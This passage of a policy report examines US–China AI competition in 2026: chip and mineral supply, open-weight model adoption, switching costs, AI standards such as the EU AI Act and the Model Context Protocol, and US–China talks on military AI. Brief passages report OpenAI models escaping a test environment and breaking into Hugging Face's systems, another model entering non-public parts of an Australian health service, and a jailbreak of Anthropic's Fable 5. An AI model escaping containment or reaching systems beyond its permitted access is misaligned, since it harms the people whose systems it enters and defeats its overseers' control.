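Bean, who is sympathetic, found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. There was a training programme with Stanford University and a planned industrial zone in the Philippines. Another project, Pax Pass, would track valuable AI goods shipped through Panama and could also help catch smuggled chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the cost of the Panama project at $50 million and mentions a proposed fund of $250 million. Four American technology companies plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, which is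 2,600 times the size of the proposed fund.

Public money on this scale will not quickly replace Chinese minerals. Rhodium reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to open. A mine that Pax Silica members started today would begin producing around the end of 2034. Until then, China can respond to new chip restrictions by withholding magnets and other materials, as it did in 2025.

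### China's offer

China offers much less hardware, but its models are cheap and often free. Rhodium reports that in 2025 people downloaded Chinese models more than two billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. That was 41 per cent of all downloads, compared with 31 per cent for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion downloads. These figures overstate China's influence to an unknown degree, because one company may download a model many times and never use it.

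American companies do better in finished services. In June 2026, eight of the 20 most popular AI products were American, with more than 1.4 billion monthly users together, and 11 were Chinese, with about 1.3 billion. Many of the Chinese products' users are probably in China, where ChatGPT is not available. Of the 20 most visited AI websites, the 16 Western sites together had more than 15 billion visits and the four Chinese sites had about a billion.

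Huawei has sold few AI chips abroad. It reportedly sought to supply small numbers to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium says these efforts had little success because the countries feared Washington's reaction. The United States holds that Huawei's chips contain American technology and break its export rules, and it has made some trade deals conditional on a promise to respect those rules. Such pressure works as long as a country would lose more by giving up American chips than it could gain from Huawei's. If Huawei could supply enough good chips, this pressure would be much weaker.

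A country that adopts an open-weight Chinese model gives up almost nothing. It can run the model on its own computers, adapt it with its own data and keep using it however relations between Washington and Beijing change. Open weights attract users but earn developers little, and some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. Beijing may also become less willing to release models as they grow more dangerous. To turn popularity into lasting influence, China would have to persuade these users to buy Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres.

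### How costly is it to switch?

Some American companies have already switched to Chinese models. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, now sends its engineers' requests by default to cheap open-weight models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot. This and other measures nearly halved its spending on AI, even though its engineers were using AI much more. Companies that send routine work to cheaper models often keep an expensive American model for the hardest tasks, such as planning. Rhodium says they can cut the cost of running models by as much as 90 per cent. At that rate, a company that spent $1 million a month on routine work and paid $2 million to switch would recover the switching cost in under three months.

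Hugging Face, which is also based in the United States, had to switch to Zhipu's GLM 5.2 after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems. It first tried commercial models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from helping. It then ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers and used it to contain the attack.

These cases show that a technically skilled company can switch models quickly. Switching would be harder for a health ministry that has tested one model for years, trained its staff on it and built records software around it. But most of that difficulty comes from the software and the staff's habits, and a ministry can reduce it by choosing software that works with several models.

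Moving to another cloud provider is harder, because a customer has to transfer its data and rewrite programs that use the old provider's tools. Governments can make switching easier by law. From January 2027, the European Union will forbid most charges for switching between cloud providers.

Chips create stronger ties because programmers have written software for Nvidia's products. A buyer that switched to Huawei today would also lose performance. By Rhodium's figures, Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power, so a data centre that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's and kept its electricity supply would have two-fifths as much computing power. Most of this loss comes from Huawei's chips being worse, and it would shrink as they improved. It is poor evidence of lock-in, because it would deter a new customer just as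 much as an existing one.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, after which even a loyal customer has to buy new ones. The buildings, power lines and trained staff remain, and a rival supplier could use most of them.

The strongest American position may be in business software. Thirty-seven American companies each earn more than $1 billion a year from software that customers rent online, and no Chinese company does. The American companies can decide which AI model their customers see first. Yet some American software already uses Chinese models. AI that writes programs also makes it cheaper for customers to replace rented software with their own, and it could help them convert programs written for Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's.

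The layers of the AI stack are less tightly connected than the term "American stack" suggests. A company in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on American chips and put an American application on top of it. An official quoted by the International Trade Administration hopes that exports will spread "American technology, standards, and values". Selling chips spreads the technology, but the buyer still chooses the model, which is the layer most likely to carry political values.

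### Countries that want more than one supplier

Governments that buy AI know that suppliers hope to lock them in, and some are trying to avoid it. They were given a reason in 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to abruptly withdraw Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, from all users. Days after the launch, someone had found a way around the model's safety restrictions. There were good security reasons for the withdrawal, but a foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on the model would have lost it overnight. Rhodium reports that the shutdown strengthened calls for countries to have their own AI.

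This complicates the think tank's strategy. Washington wants foreign countries to depend on American AI partly because it could then influence them, but the more openly it uses that influence, the more its customers will be willing to pay for an alternative. Marconi's company had a similar problem with governments that resented its terms before they could fully replace its network.

Membership of an American group gives a country only limited protection. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November 2026, and the next day the Bureau of Industry and Security released its remote-access rule, which lists Singapore as a diversion risk. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing under American export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore has more to gain from access to American chips than from leaving the group, but it now has a reason to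 want other suppliers too.

Members of Pax Silica also side with China on some questions. India and several European Union countries have indicated that they will reserve a band of radio frequencies for mobile networks, as China has done, while the United States has reserved it for Wi-Fi. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers in India regarded Pax Silica as a club whose members could control access to the chip supply chain. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents it as a source of opportunities for European business. A government can join for either reason without agreeing to help the United States stay ahead of China.

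Very few countries could build the whole AI stack themselves, and Rhodium thinks even the United States cannot. It warns that separate national projects would waste money and divide the market that allied companies need. Partial independence is cheaper. A country can own a data centre, fill it with American chips and run open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Qatar's national AI company could do this with its 100,000 chips if the American conditions allow. Such a country would still need Washington's permission to buy more chips, but it could keep its existing services running during a dispute.

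Wealthy countries also have to decide when to buy. If they buy now, they get AI sooner but must deal with the only supplier that has enough hardware. If they wait until Huawei can export in volume, they may get a lower price or fewer conditions. A contract for a few years is a sensible compromise. Servers that reach Qatar between 2026 and 2028 will probably need replacing between 2031 and 2034, when Chinese companies may be able to compete for the order. Patel forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field before then, so Washington might gain a good deal from supplying Qatar in those years even if it later lost the customer.

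## Technical standards for AI

A technical standard can outlive many generations of equipment, so governments hope that helping to set AI standards early will give them influence that outlasts any technical lead. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) quotes Stéphane Séjourné of the European Commission as saying that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". Whether this holds for AI depends on the kind of standard.

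### What there is to standardise

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 1,400 AI standards from four organisations. The standards fall roughly into four kinds.

Management standards set out how an organisation should run its AI work. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to write an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and audit itself, but it sets no limit on what a model may do. Testing standards define how to measure an AI system, so that two laboratories get comparable results. Provenance standards record where a picture or video came from. In the leading scheme, C2PA, a camera or AI tool attaches a signed record to the file, and other software can check the signature and show later edits. Anyone can strip the record out, so a missing record proves nothing about the file's origin. Agent protocols set the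 format of the messages that AI agents exchange with outside tools and each other.

| Kind of standard | Who has to adapt if it changes | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Management and risk | Staff, auditors, and lawmakers who cited it | Moderate, since companies can keep most of their procedures |
| Testing | Laboratories that run the tests | Low, since a laboratory can run old and new tests on the same model |
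| Provenance | Makers of cameras, editing software and social networks | High once many devices use it |
| Agent protocols | Every application and service that connects | High against a rival protocol, low against a new version of the same one |

Testing standards also go out of date quickly, because a test becomes much less useful once every model passes it. A country that writes the first standards therefore gains little lasting advantage.

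### Who writes them

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, set up in 2017. Each country has one vote, through its national standards body. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The ITU, whose members are governments, also writes AI standards.

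In Europe, CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which had published 18 documents and was preparing 35. The United States leaves most standards to private organisations. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models, helps companies develop voluntary standards and testing methods.

China's government plans its standards centrally. In 2024 its ministries set a goal of creating more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and helping to write more than 20 international ones. The government can introduce domestic standards quickly. A compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, a year after the authorities published a draft.

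Companies supply many of the engineers on all these committees. They can also publish a protocol themselves, without a vote, and see whether anyone uses it.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets general requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control medical devices, and technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching parts of the law. A company may ignore the standard but must then show compliance another way.

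CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) gives an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request for a standard to its listing. Drafting alone took 3.1 years for standards that the Europeans wrote themselves and 4.4 years for those based on ISO and IEC work. For AI, the Commission allowed 23 months. The table draws mainly on European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

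| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, it sets a new one of August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC, late again, aim for the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Forecasts for several standards slip to April 2027 |
| May 2026 | The European Parliament and national governments postpone the high-risk rules |
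| October 2026 | The first standard, on quality management, reaches the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Rules start for uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | Rules start for AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned |

The missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. Some governments had wanted to freeze parts of the law, and the Commission began drafting guidelines in case the standards were still not ready in 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

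CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by shortening their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The faster procedure was somewhat less open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards.

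The schedule is still tight. The quality-management standard took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its listing in the Official Journal, which the Commission announced on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The German enquiry on the draft risk-management standard began only on 11 September 2026, according to Germany's standards body (DIN, 2026). At the same pace, that standard would be listed about three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

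Europe could have relied more on international work. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and the IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to a newsletter from the European trade union confederation (ETUC, 2024). ISO's approach does differ from the AI Act's, since it focuses on risks to an organisation's own aims rather than to people's health, safety and rights. But JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee are now writing separate standards on logging and human oversight, and a company that sells worldwide may have to follow both. Faveri and colleagues also blame the political climate for the weaker cooperation.

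The EU does not seem to have lost its influence by missing its deadlines and setting later ones. Its power to set these rules comes from its market of about 450 million people rather than from a lead in AI, and companies will want to enter that market as much in 2028 as in 2026.

Setting standards for frontier models is harder. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and relied on a code of practice instead. If it requested them now and the work took the average time, they would be ready in early 2033. The Commission thinks its proposed changes would cut the average to four years, in which case the standards would be ready at the end of 2030. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the length of task that AI models can complete would double 13 times in those four years. A standard that prescribed particular tests would be useless by then, although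 one that set a procedure for choosing tests might still be useful.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to connect to outside services. An AI agent that arranges a meeting, for example, has to read a calendar. Without a common protocol, someone has to write a separate connector for every pair of application and service, so ten applications and 1,000 services would need 10,000 connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each application and each service needs only one connector, or 1,010 in total.

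Engineers from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI began contributing within weeks, by GitHub's account. OpenAI announced support for the protocol in its own products in March 2025, and Google did so in April. After a year, MCP's software kits had 97 million monthly downloads, and about 10,000 servers (programs that offer a service to AI agents) were active, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The download figures exaggerate the number of users because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. Anthropic's largest competitors adopted the protocol even though Anthropic had designed it, which is better evidence of its acceptance.

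They had less reason to fear it after December 2025, when Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund with Anthropic, and Google and Microsoft support it. The fund's board decides on money, members and new projects, while the engineers who already ran MCP still control its technical direction. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but no government has a vote. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic launched an extension they had built together, which lets services show interactive screens inside a chat. The Agentic AI Foundation credits the launch to the neutral arrangement.

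In July 2026 the maintainers rewrote the core of the protocol. Until then, a server had to keep track of its session with each application, which made large services awkward to run. In the new version every request contains all the information needed to answer it. The maintainers fixed the text on 21 May and gave developers ten weeks to test it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Some work built on the old version was incompatible with the new one, and PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising technology companies had to rebuild their servers. Previously the maintainers could make such changes without warning. They have now promised to give at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature.

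MCP is much easier to revise than to replace. Its maintainers can announce a new version and most users will follow, because they want to stay compatible with one another. The designer of a rival protocol would have to win over thousands of services one at a time, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. This lock-in protects the maintainers' position much more than any particular version of the protocol. A state that wanted influence over MCP would gain more from having engineers among the maintainers than from having helped write the 2024 text.

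This influence would not include the power to shut anyone out. MCP is open for anyone to use, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent began to support it in the spring of 2025. Unlike Marconi, who tried to keep his lead by refusing to connect with his rivals, Anthropic won its rivals over by giving up any means of refusing them. The United States therefore gets very little leverage over China from an American company having written the protocol.

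### Does China control AI standards?

China has taken part in international work on AI standards from the beginning. SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei, although the American standards institute ran the secretariat. Faveri and colleagues regard China's extensive work at ISO and the IEC as a key part of its bid to lead in AI. They also describe its domestic standards as mandatory, which is true of the labelling standard, but many Chinese national standards are only recommendations.

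Those who fear Chinese control usually point to the ITU, where China has held many technical leadership posts. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. It added that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. A standard that suits a Chinese camera maker could help it win contracts in those regions, even if nobody in Europe used the standard.

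China's committee posts and proposals measure its effort rather than its control over standards. A chair cannot pass a standard that most members oppose, as the failure of Huawei's New IP showed. An AI standard that a committee adopted over the objections of most other countries would be better evidence of control. China probably has the most influence on subjects that few other countries send experts to discuss, and other countries could reduce that influence by sending experts. China has no comparable position in the Agentic AI Foundation, whose founders and main supporters are American companies.

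### Is time running out for common rules?

Séjourné wants Europe to keep setting rules so that it does not have to follow standards set elsewhere. Faveri and colleagues give more specific reasons to hurry. Voluntary schemes are competing to lock in users, and a few, such as ISO/IEC 42001, already seem to have won. Governments also increasingly treat AI as a national security issue, and American pressure may push China into building a separate set of technologies and rules.

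The same study gives reasons to think that later chances will come. Its model for AI rules is the shipping container, which countries can all handle even though they have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road. Similarly, two governments with different AI laws could agree to accept each other's test results, even years after passing them, provided that neither law forbids what the other requires. The study also suggests that a split between Washington and Beijing might give countries such as Canada and Japan more reason to bridge the two systems. Google's charitable arm paid for the study, and Google would save money if rules were compatible, but so would smaller companies that cannot afford to make a different product for each country.

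In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an international organisation to set safety standards for advanced AI, but warned that rapid progress would make it hard to keep the standards up to date. If they are right, governments will have to revise any early safety standard often, and each revision will give countries that lost the first argument another chance to influence it.

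For protocols, though, the market does settle on a choice before formal bodies vote. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to buy equipment that followed OSI, a set of networking rules that ISO had spent more than a decade preparing. It dropped the requirement by the middle of the decade because nearly everyone was already using the internet's simpler rules. MCP won the support of the main American AI companies in about five months, whereas SC 42 would normally need about three years to publish a standard.

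Safety standards spread less easily than common protocols, because a company that adopts a protocol gains customers at once, while one that adopts an expensive safety test may only fall behind competitors that skip it. Companies will usually all accept such a test only if a law or a demanding customer requires it, so governments keep their influence over safety standards for as long as they control access to a market that companies want.

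A government has months to influence agent protocols. The American centre started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, 15 months after Anthropic released MCP. By then the main way for agents to use tools was settled, but companies were still proposing different ways for agents to prove their identity and make payments.

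## The US–China talks of 2026 and rules for military AI

Only governments can decide what their armed forces let AI do, whereas engineers can agree on a protocol for AI agents without government approval. The United States and China have put one bilateral promise about military AI in writing. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

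Both governments included the promise in their published summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily disown it. But it has no legal force, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Neither gave up much by making it, either. The United States had said in 2022 that a human would stay involved in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and there was no sign that Xi meant to let a machine make that decision. The promise does not cover the minutes before the decision, when an AI system might interpret radar signals or rank a leader's options. A false warning from such a system could start a nuclear war even if a human gave the order.

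The two governments had also held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. They never held a second one under Biden.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the same week that Anthropic published its paper on the limited time left to set conditions. The main results were a joint board for trade and another for investment. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication about AI risks to the May and September meetings together, but the specific arrangements all date from September.

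The United States and China took up AI as part of their trade talks. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the first of its kind in the two countries' trade consultations, as 秦 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

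Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that Friday night, however, the White House issued a fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It said that the countries had set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which would continue by November, and that they would open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there was no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

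China published an almost identical account the next day. Two matching accounts are firmer than a remark to journalists, though weaker than a text signed by both sides. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports that the leaders agreed on something.

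### Has anyone used the channel?

There is no public sign that either government has used the incident channel. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident either. Before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security.

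An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, the company would first have had to notice and tell Washington. American officials would then have had to decide whether to warn Beijing before they knew exactly what had happened, and Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

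According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has the same fear. Even a poorly defined channel should help a little, because officials would at least know whom to call.

The dialogue is equally lacking in detail. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention this. By 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange apart from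 the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). This arrangement would seem the natural route for a warning about a military AI system that had gone wrong, but neither government has said which channel it would use.

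### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view. It uses the words "the two sides agreed" about a plan to develop the wider relationship but not about AI, and it does not mention military AI.

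A second account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that he and Xi were very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed exactly what it meant. Neither government has published a list of the guardrails.

The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview he described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

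Bessent's first version would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target. The other would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, because a human had launched the operation. Neither version defines what counts as being involved, and an officer who approves 100 targets an hour without time to examine them would arguably satisfy both. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

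It would also be hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. If the two presidents did agree on this, they have a shared intention that either could abandon without the other noticing. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is equally hard to check, but it is at least in writing.

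On the same trip Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His position is compatible with Bessent's, since a government can limit its own army and still oppose rules for its companies. But it makes a treaty unlikely while Trump is president. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

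### Declarations that fewer powers sign

Governments have also tried to agree on broader rules for military AI. The United States proposed a political declaration in February 2023 and formally launched it that November. Countries that endorse it agree to review the legality of military AI systems, test them, train the people who use them, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia were not among them.

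China took part in REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a non-binding document.

| REAIM summit | Countries that endorsed its document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

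The 2023 document was a general call to action, while the 2026 one set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The more specific wording may have put some governments off, but the American refusal also fits the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI. The Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrain themselves if their rivals don't.

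The Seoul document included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the document, but accepted much the same idea in Lima two months later. It may have objected to something else in the text, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, as an equal, rather than endorse a document that American allies had organised.

### The deadline for autonomous weapons

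The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, since 2014. The talks take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Governments gave the expert group in Geneva the more modest task of drawing up the "elements of an instrument" in time for a review conference in November 2026. Its drafts would ban weapons that no one could use lawfully and require human judgement and control over the rest. Even if every country had accepted those elements, diplomats would still have had to turn them into a treaty, so Guterres's deadline will pass without one.

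Most countries want to go further. In December 2024, 166 of them voted in the UN General Assembly for more talks in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. When a similar resolution came up in late 2025, the United States voted against it too.

China says it supports a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and one with a working off switch would fall outside the definition, so the ban would require China to give up almost nothing.

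### China, the United Nations and Manchester

Outside military matters, China has presented itself as the great power that wants global rules. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China announced it a year later, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The United States shows no sign of joining. The organisation could still help countries that want training and cheap AI, and it would give China influence over an agenda the United States had no part in setting.

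China also wants the United Nations to be central to AI governance. A Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated this on 28 September and added that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China has an interest in a forum where most members are developing countries and the United States has one vote. It gave up little by taking this position, because UN work on AI has so far imposed no limits on anyone's models.

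In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Britain hopes to bring both powers into a new agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants to use the year to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

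The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus. Stan reports that the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, has asked it not to govern AI. Britain could probably get a sentence on human control into the compact, since Xi said much the same in Shenzhen. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder to get, because companies would have to reveal information they now keep private. If the final compact contains only the sentence on control, it will add little to what the two powers already say.

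### Does a large lead bring agreement, or a shared fear?

Some people go further than Anthropic and think Beijing will bargain seriously only while the United States is far ahead. The opposite view is that rivals agree when they are nearly equal, or when something frightens them both. The record since 2024 is short but allows a rough comparison of the two views.

| Date | American lead | Main source of alarm | Result between the two powers |
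|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Seven to ten months | No particular event | Written promise on nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | Little changed, but R1 made it look smaller | In Washington, China's progress | China signs a declaration in Paris, the United States refuses |
| September 2026 | About eight months | Warnings of catastrophe from AI companies | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | About eight months | The same warnings | Xi's appeal and Bessent's account |

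The lead in months barely changed, so it cannot explain why talks went from one promise to nothing and then to a regular dialogue. The lead in ability may have grown, because AI now progresses further in eight months. At METR's latest pace, eight months makes nearly a fivefold difference in time horizons, compared with about twofold at its earlier pace. But Beijing had already signed declarations at international AI summits in Britain in 2023 and in Paris in 2025, where Washington refused to sign. Those signatures weaken an argument that someone who agrees with Anthropic could make, that the growing lead brought Beijing into talks in 2026.

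It is unclear whether Beijing was serious, because nobody has yet offered it something it wants in return for a real concession, such as admitting inspectors or delaying a model. The best available evidence is from nuclear arms control. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States had more than 5,000. China has refused for years to discuss limits on its arsenal, arguing that the United States and Russia should reduce theirs first. The overwhelming American lead has made China less willing to bargain over nuclear weapons, much as it did the Soviet Union in 1946.

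Chips give Washington less to bargain with than they seemed to. Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips. If so, Washington can expect little in return for selling more H200s. A better chip might be more tempting, but selling it would reduce the US lead that was supposed to give Washington leverage.

The idea that near-parity leads to agreement is no better supported. When the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 led many Americans to believe that China had almost caught up, American officials called for tighter chip controls, and a few weeks later the United States refused to sign in Paris. The change of president also matters, since Biden's officials might well have signed. But nothing in that episode suggests that the belief in near-parity made Washington more willing to negotiate. A Chinese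 model as good as an American one would not by itself create the mutual vulnerability that helped the Cold War superpowers to agree.

There is more evidence for shared alarm. On 14 September, ten days before Trump received Xi at the White House, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Amodei had called for a slowdown that weekend. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said there was "a growing need" for cooperation. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement was almost impossible, but said the presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries, which they did before going slightly further.

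The two governments were alarmed by different things, however. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering", and Trump said that regulation would help China overtake the United States. The known incidents of 2026 were also modest and mostly concerned American companies' models, so neither president faced an AI emergency involving the other country. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders and led to a direct line between Washington and Moscow within eight months. A worse AI incident might have a similar effect, but it could equally drive the United States and China apart, because Bessent already complains of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and American officials might blame Beijing before they knew the cause.

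The dates of the talks fit the diplomatic calendar better than they fit changes in the AI lead or the timing of incidents. AI was on the agenda, alongside tariffs, farm goods and coal, at meetings the presidents would have held anyway. In September they said they intended to attend the summits each was hosting, the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and the G20 in Miami, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A fourth meeting is due in Miami this month. With so many meetings, a government that fails to get a minor promise at one can ask again at the next, so there is little evidence that the window for such promises is closing.

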